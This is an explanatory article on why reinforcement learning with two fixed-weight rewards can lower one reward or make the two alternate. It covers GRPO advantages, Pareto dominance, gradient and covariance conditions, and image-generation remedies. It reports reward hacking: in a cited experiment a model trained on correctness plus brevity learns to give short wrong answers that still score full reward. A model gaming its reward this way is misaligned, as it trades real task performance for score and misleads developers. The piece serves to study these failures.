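# Competitive degradation in reinforcement learning with two rewards and fixed linear weights

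## Two rewards, one weighted sum, and what counts as degradation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language and image models usually care about more than one quality, such as whether an answer is both correct and brief, or whether a picture both matches its prompt and resembles a given subject. They commonly write one reward for each quality, multiply each by a weight that stays fixed throughout training, and train on the sum. With two rewards, sometimes both improve, but in other runs one rises while the other falls, or they alternate between rising and falling. Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) called this pattern competitive degradation in *From Competition to Synergy*, a paper on image generation.

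In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with two rewards. One gives 1 point for a correct answer, and the other gives 1 point for any response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one sample problem, the model had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. After training on correctness alone, it worked through the problem and answered correctly in 205 tokens, just over the limit. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it gave a wrong answer in eight tokens, without any working. Both responses score 1 point under the sum.

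### From two rewards to one update

The policy π is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, where π(y | x) is the probability of output y given prompt x. For a language model, this is the product of the successive tokens' probabilities. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) treats the whole completion as one action. A reward r(x, y) is a score for one output, and the expected reward J(π) is the average of r over the training prompts and the policy's outputs for them. Because the rewards here are 0 or 1, the expected correctness reward J₁ is the model's accuracy, and the expected brevity reward J₂ is the share of its responses that stay under the limit.

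The fixed weighted sum is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Because expectation is linear, its expected value is w₁J₁ + w₂J₂, which training is meant to increase.

It does so with a policy gradient, an estimate, made from sampled outputs, of the direction in which to change the model's parameters. For a whole output, the formula that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives comes down to

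∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than a baseline. The second factor is the direction that makes y more likely. The update raises the probability of y when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative, and a larger magnitude of A makes the change stronger.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples n outputs, scores them R₁ to Rₙ, and standardises:

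Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it may include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution drifts away from a reference model's. GRPO adds this penalty to the loss without changing the rewards, as *Part I* (2025) explains. According to Lambert, many set-ups for training reasoning models now omit it.

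Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the remainder problem and both weights are 1. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433 (dividing by four).

| Attempt | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 205 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Wrong guess, 8 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
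| Another wrong guess, 8 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Correctness alone would push the one right answer up strongly and everything else down. The sum pushes the right answer and each of the two guesses up equally, so the guesses together get twice the push of the right answer. Doubling the weight on correctness turns the totals into 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the advantages into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the guesses drop out of the update. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged. An attempt's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If the fourth attempt had been both right and short, the totals would have been 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the long right answer would have received −0.58, the same as the guesses.

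Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that combining rewards into one number can discard vital information and lead to incorrect solutions. He imagined a home entertainment system whose reward is the number of people paying attention to it, so a reward of 2 could come from any two people. He also simulated a track with two loops that meet at a fork and one source of reward on each loop. He argued that an agent trained on the sum will find it optimal to circle one loop and will have no incentive ever to travel the other. The loops mirror each other, so an agent that picked a loop at random at every fork should collect about the same total and satisfy both sources, but the sum gives it no reason to prefer doing so. Shelton's own algorithm, which gave each source a limited vote over the agent's actions, settled on picking loops at random.

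### The Pareto front and dominated outcomes

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Both definitions are standard. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) states them in terms of expected rewards, so they compare whole policies, not single outputs. A policy on the front can't gain accuracy without losing some brevity, or the reverse. A dominated outcome lies off the front, which means some attainable policy is better on one of the two and no worse on the other.

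Invented figures show why a training curve does not separate the two. Two runs start from the same model, with 80% accuracy and 20% short answers, and train it on the equally weighted sum. The first ends at 60% accuracy and 70% short answers, the second at 55% and 65%. In both runs, accuracy falls while brevity and the sum rise. The sum goes from 1.00 to 1.30 in the first run and to 1.20 in the second.

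If no attainable policy dominates either the starting point or the end of the first run, then the first run moved along the front. It lost twenty points of accuracy and gained fifty of brevity, which is a net gain at equal weights. A developer who dislikes the result disagrees with the choice of weights. At three to one in favour of accuracy, the move would have been a loss, because the starting point would have scored 2.6 and the end point 2.5. The second run is a training failure whatever the relative weights, since the same model could have scored five points higher on both accuracy and brevity.

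The argument is short. If one policy dominates another, its weighted sum is higher for every pair of positive weights, so a dominated policy cannot be the one that maximises the sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general version, which covers any strictly increasing way of combining the objectives. The converse fails: a run can miss the maximum of its own sum and still end somewhere on the front. (Whether some choice of fixed weights can reach every point of the front is a separate matter.)

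For real models, "attainable" has to mean attainable from the same starting model with comparable data and computing power, because a larger model would dominate almost anything. With a KL penalty, training maximises the weighted sum minus a penalty for drift from the reference model, so it may correctly reject a policy that is better on both rewards but far from that model.

### Which comparisons tell them apart

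*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning for language models, shows the kind of curve that usually prompts concern about degradation. An agent was trained on a linear sum of five rewards, one for accuracy and four for behaviour such as avoiding redundant steps. Around step 1302, the behavioural scores were still rising while accuracy was falling. The book attributes this to the linear sum, in which each component is rewarded independently, so a model can gain reward on the easy components while becoming less accurate. This mechanism is plausible, but the curve alone fits a move along the Pareto front just as well as a dominated outcome.

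Training on each reward alone is the easiest check, and it shows how high each objective can go without competition from the other. If accuracy also falls in a run that rewards only accuracy, the second reward is not the cause, and the problem is probably in the grader or the training settings. Single-reward runs provide little information about policies that balance the two objectives. In the remainder example, training on correctness alone produced a correct answer about five tokens over the limit, which suggests that a response could be both correct and short. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a third run that rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. The response was correct and short, so it dominated the eight-token guess on that prompt. Showing that one policy dominates another requires averages over many prompts.

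The next step is to plot the weighted sum. If it falls along with accuracy, training is failing at its own objective, and the lost accuracy can't be explained as a trade for the other reward. If the sum rises while accuracy falls, the result is harder to interpret. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, correct format and controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. Training was improving its objective over those steps, but whether it was heading for a good maximum or a poor one depends on what else the same model could have reached under the same weights.

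So the decisive comparison is with another policy that is better on every objective. Yuan and colleagues report enough results to attempt this comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct several times, changing only the method of weighting the rewards, and scored each version out of 100 on three sets of mathematics problems. Their method, AMRP, shifts weight during training towards rewards that are lagging, unstable or stagnant. DRBO-delta, an earlier method, also changes the weights during training, but uses a simpler rule.

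| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with the fixed sum lowered the model's accuracy by eighteen points. AMRP avoided that loss, but it scored about 24 points lower than the fixed-weight run on format and 25 lower on length, and its mean is lower at equal weights. Anyone who cares mainly about right answers will prefer AMRP, but that preference is an argument for different weights. DRBO-delta is more informative because it beats the fixed-weight run on all three averages. Its margins on format and length are little more than a point, and the fixed-weight run was about two points ahead on both in the hardest of the three problem sets,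 from the AIME competition. Still, DRBO-delta's gain of nearly fourteen points of accuracy, with almost no average loss on format or length, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the drop in accuracy was unavoidable.

The same experiment went differently on a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base. Fixed equal weights raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87, format from 19.93 to 97.80 and length from 68.51 to 97.80, and none of the alternatives compared dominated this result. This doesn't prove that the result is on the Pareto front, because an untested policy could still dominate it, and nobody can compute the front directly for a large model.

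### Other names for overlapping failures

Three papers from 2026 use different terms for much the same problem. Lu and Jiang use "cross-objective interference" for cases where training on a combined score improves some objectives while others degrade, whether the weights are fixed or changing. Yuan and colleagues use "reward-profile collapse" for the loss of information when different combinations of rewards add up to the same total, which biases learning towards the easier rewards. Li and colleagues define "multi-reward hacking" as occurring when any policy that maximises the combined reward does worse on the true reward than some other policy with a lower combined reward.

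The true reward in that definition is what the developer wants, which is never available during training. This makes the definition stricter than the dominance test. Short wrong answers could lie on the Pareto front of correctness and brevity, and could even maximise an equally weighted sum of the two, but Li and colleagues would still count them as a failure if the developer mainly wanted the problems solved.

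## Why a step on the weighted sum can lower one reward, and when the two oscillate

Whether a step on the weighted sum lowers one of the rewards depends on how the two objectives pull on the model's parameters.

### The gradient condition

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the expected rewards J₁ and J₂. Each is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that points in the direction in which its objective rises fastest. A step of size η on the fixed weighted sum changes the parameters by η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂). For a small step, the change in J₂ is close to the inner product of g₂ with that change:

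change in J₂ ≈ η [ w₁(g₁·g₂) + w₂|g₂|² ]

The term w₂|g₂|² is the gain from J₂'s own share of the step, and it is never negative. The term w₁(g₁·g₂) is the side effect of J₁'s share. J₂ falls when the gradients conflict (g₁·g₂ < 0) and the side effect is larger in magnitude than the gain. At a given angle between the gradients, the side effect grows with the length of g₁, so an objective with a short gradient is more at risk. A reward that the model almost never earns usually has a short gradient, because few of the model's samples carry information about how to earn it.

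How small the step must be depends on how quickly the gradients change. Lu and Jiang prove that, for an update direction d, the change in an objective is at least η times the inner product of its gradient with d, minus ½Lη²|d|², where L limits how fast that gradient can change. So if the inner product is positive, a short enough step is certain to raise the objective. By the same reasoning, a short enough step is certain to lower it if the inner product is negative.

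Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of J₁ and J₂ are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Then g₁·g₂ = −4, |g₁|² = 16 and |g₂|² = 2. With both weights at ½, J₁ changes by ½(16) + ½(−4) = 6 per unit of step size, and J₂ changes by ½(−4) + ½(2) = −1. The weighted sum therefore rises by ½(6) + ½(−1) = 2.5, so the step improves the training objective while lowering J₂.

If the weights add up to 1, J₂ stops falling once −4(1 − w₂) + 2w₂ reaches zero, which happens at w₂ = 2/3. Any larger w₂ makes it rise. J₁ starts to fall when w₂ passes 0.8. Between those values both objectives improve. At w₂ = 0.75, for example, J₁ rises at a rate of 1 and J₂ at 0.5. Such a window exists whenever two conflicting gradients do not point in exactly opposite directions. It moves during training, however, because the gradients change with the model, and weights that were inside it at the first step may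 be outside it at the hundredth. (Gradient-projection methods leave the weights alone and remove the conflicting part of each gradient instead.)

A conflict between gradients is no proof that anything has gone wrong. At an interior optimum of the sum, no small change to the parameters can raise it any further, so its gradient is zero:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0, or g₁ = −(w₂/w₁)g₂

At the maximum of the weighted sum, the gradients of the two rewards point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. Conflicting gradients late in training can therefore occur in a successful run as well as a failed one.

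A reward can fall even when measurements show no conflict between the gradients. Lu and Jiang tracked the cosine of the angle between the objectives' gradients on three models and found it mostly non-negative, drifting towards zero, even though accuracy fell in some of their runs. If every cosine were non-negative, small steps along the exact gradient of the weighted sum could not lower accuracy. In practice, though, gradients are estimated from a few samples, and common optimisers rescale each parameter's update separately, which can turn a step that would not have lowered a reward into one that does. The accuracy in a published curve may also come from test problems, while the gradients come from training problems.

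### The covariance law

Separate gradients for each reward are expensive to compute in a large model. Lu and Jiang derived a second condition that needs only the rewards of the model's own outputs. It starts from an idealised step, in which training picks new output probabilities directly and ignores the parameters behind them. For one prompt, let p(y) be the current probability of output y and R(y) its weighted sum of rewards. The new policy p⁺ is the distribution q that maximises

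E_q[R] − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q[R] is the average total under q, and KL(q ‖ p), the KL divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. A larger η makes movement cheaper. The solution is

p⁺(y) = p(y) e^{ηR(y)} / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, replace p(y) e^{ηR(y)} with Z p⁺(y) in the expression above. It becomes (log Z − KL(q ‖ p⁺))/η, which is largest when q equals p⁺. One consequence is that the step can only reweight outputs the model already produces. An output with zero probability stays at zero, however good it is.

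When η is small, e^{ηR} is close to 1 + ηR, and Z is close to 1 + ηR̄, where R̄ is the policy's average total. Dividing one by the other gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [ 1 + η(R(y) − R̄) ]

Each output gains or loses probability in proportion to its distance from the average. Multiplying both sides by r₂(y) and adding up over all outputs gives the change in the expected value of r₂:

change in J₂ ≈ η · E[ r₂(R − R̄) ] = η · Cov(r₂, R)

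This is the covariance law. A small step raises an objective if outputs with an above-average total also tend to have an above-average score on that objective, and lowers it if they tend to score worse. With many prompts, the relevant quantity is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Because R is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r₂, R) = w₁Cov(r₁, r₂) + w₂Var(r₂)

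The covariance law has the same form as the gradient condition, with a covariance in place of the inner product and a variance in place of the squared length. Lu and Jiang show that the law also holds, to first order, for a natural gradient step on a policy with a separate parameter for every possible output. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so raising the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of others, on the same prompt and on different ones. The law does not account for these side effects.

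GRPO also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough from its value under the old policy. Lu and Jiang prove that clipping preserves the direction of change if the part of the update it removes is small compared with the amount by which the unclipped update would have improved the objective.

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a problem, a correct long one and a wrong short one. Correctness has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6, so the correct answer totals 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. At even odds, the covariance of correctness with the total is

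0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05

With a step size of 1, the law therefore gives an accuracy loss of about five percentage points. The exact step multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^{0.2}, which raises its probability from 50% to 55%. Ten steps multiply the odds by e², which raises the probability to 88%.

With only these two answers available, this decline moves the policy along the Pareto front until the weighted sum reaches its maximum. A negative covariance shows that an objective is about to fall, but not whether a better policy was available.

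### Why an objective can turn around

The covariance depends on the policy because it compares each output with the policy's current average. As training raises that average, an output that was above it can end up below it. Lu and Jiang point out that a fixed sum can therefore improve an objective early in training and degrade it later, even if the two objectives do not conflict on the Pareto front.

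Two extensions of the example show reversals in opposite directions. Both keep the weights at 0.4 and 0.6 and the step size at 1. In the first, the model also has a 1% chance of giving an answer that is both correct and short, which earns a weighted total of 1.0, and the other two answers are equally likely. In the second, no answer is both correct and short. The model initially gives a wrong long answer, which earns nothing, 90% of the time, the correct long answer 9% of the time, and the wrong short answer 1% of the time.

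| Step | Correct, when a good short answer exists | Short, same run | Correct, when none exists | Short, same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 34% | 76% | 38% | 11% |
| 10 | 55% | 94% | 50% | 41% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99% | 14% | 86% |

When a correct short answer exists, accuracy falls for about five steps while the wrong short answer becomes more likely relative to the correct long one. Accuracy then recovers because the probability of the correct short answer grows faster than that of either. A developer who stopped the run at step 5 would see competitive degradation, even though both objectives would be near their maximum by step 20.

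When no such answer exists, accuracy rises to about 51% and then keeps falling. Training first reinforces the correct long answer because its total is 0.4 and the average total starts at 0.042. The average passes 0.4 between steps 8 and 9. From then on, the correct long answer is below average and loses probability to the wrong short one. The weights never change, and the weighted sum rises at every step in both runs.

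Each of these curves changes direction once and can't do so again. Accuracy equals a given value only when a certain sum of three exponentials, one for each distinct total, is zero. Such a sum has at most two zeros, so accuracy can equal any given value at most twice. A curve that changed direction twice would have to cross some value three times. More distinct totals allow more changes of direction, as does averaging over many prompts, but a change of sign in the covariance does not by itself produce a repeating pattern.

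The recovery in the first run also depends on how probable the good answer is at the start. If its probability were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, accuracy would fall to about 2%, around step 21, before rising. Even that recovery assumes exact steps, whereas real training learns only from the outputs it samples. With eight or sixteen attempts per prompt, it would almost never sample a one-in-a-million answer, so the run would settle on the wrong short answer, which is now a dominated outcome. This is consistent with Lu and Jiang's analysis of where training converges, in which the guarantee of progress weakens when the policy gives little probability to the output with the highest total.

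### When two rewards take turns

Oscillation is a stronger claim than reversal. It means that one reward rises while the other falls, then the two swap, again and again. The simplest model in which to look for it has one parameter, θ, and two objectives with different best values:

J₁ = −½(θ − 1)² and J₂ = −½(θ + 1)²

J₁ is highest at θ = 1 and J₂ at θ = −1. Between those points, every move raises one and lowers the other. With weights of ½, the sum is −½(θ² + 1), which is highest at θ = 0, and its gradient is −θ. A step of size η therefore multiplies θ by 1 − η. If η is below 1, θ moves towards zero without crossing it, so one objective falls the whole way while the other rises.

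Training with small, exact steps on a fixed weighted sum can't cycle, however many parameters the model has. Each step raises the sum unless the gradient is already zero, so training can't return to an earlier policy, which would have a lower sum. Gradient steps are small enough if the step size is below 2/L, where L is again the limit on how fast the gradient changes. The idealised probability step behind the covariance law needs no size limit, because it changes the policy only if another policy gives a higher average total. By contrast, a method that adjusts the weights during training, such as one using Lagrange multipliers, has no fixed sum to climb and can oscillate.

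Steps that are too long do produce alternation. With η = 1.5, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so the model keeps jumping over the best compromise:

| Step | θ | J₁ | J₂ | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.18 | −0.98 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.72 | −0.32 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.41 | −0.61 | −0.505 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.501 |

At every step one objective rises and the other falls, and the next step reverses them. The sum keeps rising throughout, and the swings shrink toward zero. At η = 2 the swings would stay the same size, and above 2 they would grow. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, causes overshoot at much shorter steps. If each update includes nine-tenths of the previous one and η is 0.1, θ goes from 0.4 to about −0.24 in nine steps and then swings back, with each swing about 60% as large as the last.

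Training can also oscillate if each batch carries information about only one reward. GRPO can produce such batches by accident. If every attempt at a prompt is correct, correctness does not vary within the group, so only brevity affects the update. Suppose the batches alternate strictly between the two rewards, with a step of 0.5, including the reward's weight. A batch for J₁ moves θ halfway towards 1, and the next batch moves it halfway towards −1. θ settles into a permanent alternation between 1/3 and −1/3. J₁ swings between −0.22 and −0.89, and J₂ does the opposite. In general, θ ends up step/(2 − step) from zero after each update, so a step of 0.05 leaves a swing of only about 0.026 on either side. Including both rewards equally in every batch removes the alternation.

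In practice, batches rarely alternate strictly between the two rewards. If each batch carries information about only one reward, chosen at random, θ wanders around zero with a standard deviation of √(step/(2 − step)), which is 0.58 for a step of 0.5 and 0.16 for a step of 0.05. This is larger than the regular swing at the same step size. Within this range the two objectives mostly move in opposite directions, because they depend on the same parameter in opposite ways. Sampling noise can therefore look like competition between the rewards, and a see-saw pattern in the curves is not enough to distinguish them.

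### Weights that drift while the settings stay fixed

Normalisation weakens the argument against cycles because it changes the rewards' effective weights as the policy changes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), an analysis of how policy-gradient methods weight their samples, quantifies this effect for a reward of 0 or 1. If the policy earns the reward with probability p, subtracting the group's mean makes the update's strength proportional to p(1 − p). Also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes it proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

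If a developer standardises each reward separately and brevity rises from 50% to 98%, its push on the model falls by a factor of about 3.6. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would fall by a factor of nearly 13. Standardising therefore keeps the effective weight of a nearly perfected reward much higher than the raw sum would, even though the nominal weight stays the same.

This drift does not necessarily cause cycles. For separately standardised rewards of 0 or 1, small exact steps still increase a fixed quantity, the weighted sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over rewards and prompts, because the slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). One objective may fall when a step on the original sum would not have lowered it, but the run cannot cycle. When GRPO standardises the total over many prompts, the standard deviation of a prompt's totals generally depends on more than their average, so there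 is usually no such fixed quantity. The argument against cycling then no longer applies, but this does not show that cycles happen.

An exact calculation of GRPO's average behaviour suggests that the policy settles rather than oscillating. Li and colleagues calculated the update for a policy with three actions and two fixed weights by enumerating every possible group of eight samples. The policy converged to a single action under some weights and to a mixture under others. For example, when the auxiliary reward's weight was 0.9 times the primary's, 74% of the probability ended up on one action and 26% on another.

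In a third case, the outcome depended on the starting policy. With the auxiliary weight at a fifth of the primary weight, a policy that began with 45% probability on the action favoured by the primary reward and 5% on the one favoured by the auxiliary reward converged to the primary action. A policy that began with 10% and 60% on those actions converged to the auxiliary one. All of these outcomes are resting points, so neither run oscillates. But because two runs with the same weights can converge to different actions, someone comparing them could easily describe the training as unstable.

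### How much oscillation anyone has measured

Published measurements of two rewards alternately improving under fixed weights seem to be rare, and none of the results below is one. Huang and colleagues make the clearest claim, writing that optimisation "oscillates between objectives" when they train an image generator on a fixed sum. However, they don't report measuring oscillation over time, and they describe their training curves as one-way changes. With equal weights, likeness to the subject improved while prompt-following collapsed. Raising the weight on prompt-following by 50% prevented the collapse, but the model then learned likeness poorly. This is a difference between runs with different weights, and each run could have moved steadily in its own direction.

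Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to conflict between the rewards of individual images. Across 300 groups of twelve images, they found that 50.2% of images scored above their group's average on one reward and below it on the other. But two unrelated rewards with roughly symmetrical scores would disagree in this way about half the time, so the result shows only that the rewards often disagree, not that they tend to oppose each other.

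The covariance law also does not explain the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw with equal weights. They standardise each reward within its group before adding, so the covariance of the prompt-following reward with the combined score is proportional to w_prompt + w_identity × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Since ρ can't be lower than −1, this covariance is never negative when the weights are equal. The cause must be something the law leaves out, such as parameters shared between outputs, steps that are too long, or noise. Noise is plausible because training covered 10,000 examples in 1,250 steps, or about eight prompts per update.

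In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked several training signals in a model that handles both images and text. The reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps, while accuracy on reasoning problems fluctuated the most. They measured instability by dividing a signal's standard deviation over a recent window by the sum of its averages in the two halves of that window. Accuracy scored about 0.3 and formatting close to zero. It isn't clear whether the weights in that run were fixed, but the two rewards were not rising and falling in alternation, since formatting was nearly flat while accuracy fluctuated.

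The same paper compares a run with equal, fixed weights to its own method, which changes the weights during training. Phan and colleagues describe differences in how fast formatting and accuracy improved, but they don't report any alternation between the two. They smoothed the curves, however, which could hide rapid alternation.

Rewards often fluctuate in runs of this kind. In *AdaVDR* (2026), a paper on training models to research questions about videos, the raw reward swung substantially for all three variants of GRPO, and the differences between them became visible only after smoothing. *AdaVDR* plots a single training reward per run, so we can't tell from the swings whether the reward's components were competing.

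*Predictable GRPO* (2026) tests for overshoot more directly, though in a simpler setting. It models the training reward as something like a weight on a damped spring, with momentum and delays in the update acting as inertia. Such a system oscillates if the damping is too weak. The paper fits this model to runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three language models and groups of 4 and 16 samples. The reward curves started slowly, rose quickly and levelled off, as in a system with enough damping to avoid oscillating. Larger groups reduced the scatter between runs without changing the shape of the curves. These runs did not set two rewards against each other, so they show only that GRPO at ordinary settings need not overshoot.

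A convincing measurement would need both rewards on a fixed set of test prompts, without smoothing, from several runs. Lu and Jiang's definition of interference is a starting point for separating real changes from noise. Under it, an objective counts as degraded only if it falls from its peak by more than its typical change between evaluations and by more than 15% of its observed range, while another objective improves after that peak. Oscillation would require falls of that size to alternate between the two rewards more than once.

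The single-reward check is useful here too, because a reward can fall even when it is trained alone. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward and by 0.141 when the model trained on an equal-weight sum of three rewards. Repeating the run with larger batches and then with shorter steps would help separate the remaining explanations. Larger batches reduce swings caused by sampling noise but not overshoot, while shorter steps reduce both.

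## Image generation: likeness to the subject against following the prompt

In subject-driven image generation, a model receives a picture of a subject and a written prompt, and must draw that subject in the scene the prompt describes. One example from Huang and colleagues pairs a photo of a cat with the prompt "A cat in a police outfit". The model can fail by drawing a different cat in uniform or by drawing the right cat without the uniform. A near-copy of the reference picture scores well on likeness whatever the prompt, so training can easily improve likeness while making the model worse at following the prompt.

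Huang and colleagues started from UNO, a model that already did this task well. They froze its network and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their likeness reward, DINO-Seg, cuts the subject out of both pictures and compares the cut-outs using DINOv2, a network that turns images into lists of features. Their prompt reward, HPS-v3, is a model of human preferences between images. Its score depends on how attractive a picture looks as well as how well it fits the prompt, so a lower score does not always mean that the model follows the prompt less closely.

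### How GRPO trains an image model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps (25 of them in this training set-up). UNO is a flow-matching model, a type of diffusion model in which a half-finished picture is a mixture of the clean image x₀ and pure noise x₁:

z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The network predicts how z_t should change as t falls from 1 to 0. Normally this process is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. This is a problem for GRPO, which needs varied attempts and steps whose probabilities it can raise or lower.

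Following earlier work, Huang and colleagues add fresh noise at every step during training and apply a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. Each step now draws the next, slightly cleaner picture, z_next, from a Gaussian centred on a prediction μ. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the step is −|z_next − μ|²/(2s²), where s is the size of the added noise. To make a step more likely, training moves μ towards z_next.

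GRPO then works much as it does for text, with groups of twelve pictures for the same reference and prompt. It applies each finished picture's advantage to the denoising steps that produced it. Huang and colleagues left out the KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the model for moving away from UNO.

### What the fixed sum did to each objective

They standardised each reward within its group of twelve and then added the two advantages with fixed weights:

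A = w_id·A_id + w_prompt·A_prompt

The two runs weighted likeness and prompt-following 1:1 and 1:1.5. Huang and colleagues write that optimisation oscillates between the objectives, but they plot the training curves without stating their values and give numerical scores only for the finished models. The scores below come from DreamBench, a test set with 30 subjects. DINO measures likeness to the reference picture, and CLIP-T measures how well the generated picture matches the prompt.

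| Training | DINO | CLIP-T | HPS-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UNO) | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Supervised, same data | 0.762 | 0.307 | 7.43 |
| RPO | 0.852 | 0.237 | 4.47 |
| Fixed sum, 1:1 | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Fixed sum, 1:1.5 | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |

With equal weights, likeness rose by 0.101 and HPS-v3 fell by almost half. CLIP-T also fell sharply, which suggests that the model was ignoring prompts as well as drawing uglier pictures. The second run had much milder effects. It still finished 0.041 above UNO on DINO, so Huang and colleagues' statement that it substantially compromised likeness is true only in comparison with the equal-weight run. It lost 0.31 on HPS-v3, but supervised training on the same data lost 0.44 without competing rewards, so a loss of this size is weak evidence of competition.

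RPO, an earlier method, learns from pairs of better and worse pictures, ranked by the harmonic mean of the two rewards. The harmonic mean penalizes a low score on either reward more than a plain average does. RPO's results were almost the same as those of the equal-weight sum, so this kind of collapse can happen without a linear sum.

### Cancelling advantages within one picture

Huang and colleagues trace the failure to pictures on which the two rewards disagree, roughly half of the total. Suppose a picture has an advantage of +1.2 for likeness and −1.1 for following the prompt. With both weights at 1, the total is +0.1, so training makes the picture slightly more likely even though it fails to follow the prompt. In their own illustration, a picture that fails to follow the prompt gets a total advantage of +0.1, and one that fails on likeness gets +0.08.

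It is less clear that this cancellation causes the damage. The policy gradient is linear in the advantage, so, ignoring clipping, adding the two advantages for each picture gives the same update as adding the two objectives' gradients. Cancellation can slow learning or make it noisier, because fewer pictures carry a strong signal. But a picture with an advantage of 0.1 affects the update much less than one with an advantage of 2, so it is hard to see how pictures with small advantages could halve the HPS-v3 score.

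The stronger complaint is that a sum gives partial credit for pictures nobody wants. Synergy-Aware Reward Shaping (SARS), the first of their two remedies, changes the objective to deal with this. It adds a term that depends on whether the two advantages agree:

S = tanh(A_id × A_prompt)

A_SARS = w_id·A_id + w_prompt·A_prompt + α·S, if either advantage is positive

A_SARS = w_id·A_id + w_prompt·A_prompt − α·S, if neither is

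The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The sign changes in the second case because the product of two negative advantages is positive, so without the change a picture that is poor on both rewards would earn a bonus for consistency. The examples below use weights of 1 and their preferred α of 0.5.

| Likeness advantage | Prompt advantage | Plain sum | With SARS |
|---|---|---|---|
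| +1 | +1 | +2.00 | +2.38 |
| +1.2 | −1.1 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| +2.5 | −0.5 | +2.00 | +1.58 |
| −1 | −1 | −2.00 | −2.38 |

SARS turns the near-cancelling picture in the second row into one that training discourages. It barely touches the third, which has excellent likeness and a below-average match to the prompt, because the penalty can never exceed α. If near-copies of the reference score like that, SARS still rewards them strongly. (Researchers working on language models have tried the blunter remedy of discarding outputs with conflicting rewards.)

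### Weights that change as the picture forms

The second remedy depends on when a picture takes shape. Huang and colleagues measured the coarse and fine structure of half-finished pictures and found that the overall layout settles early, while detail builds up throughout. They reasoned that the prompt mostly governs layout and that likeness depends on detail. Time-Aware Dynamic Weighting (TDW) therefore favours the prompt reward in early denoising steps and likeness in late ones. If k counts the steps from pure noise, the weight on the prompt is

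- 0.7 for k < 6
- 0.3 + 0.4·[1 − σ(λ(k − c))] for 6 ≤ k < 22
- 0.3 for k ≥ 22

and the weight on likeness is 1 minus that. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), c is the midpoint of the transition, and λ sets how abrupt it is.

They call the combination of SARS and TDW Customized-GRPO. Removing one part at a time gives these scores:

| Training | DINO | CLIP-T | HPS-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UNO) | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
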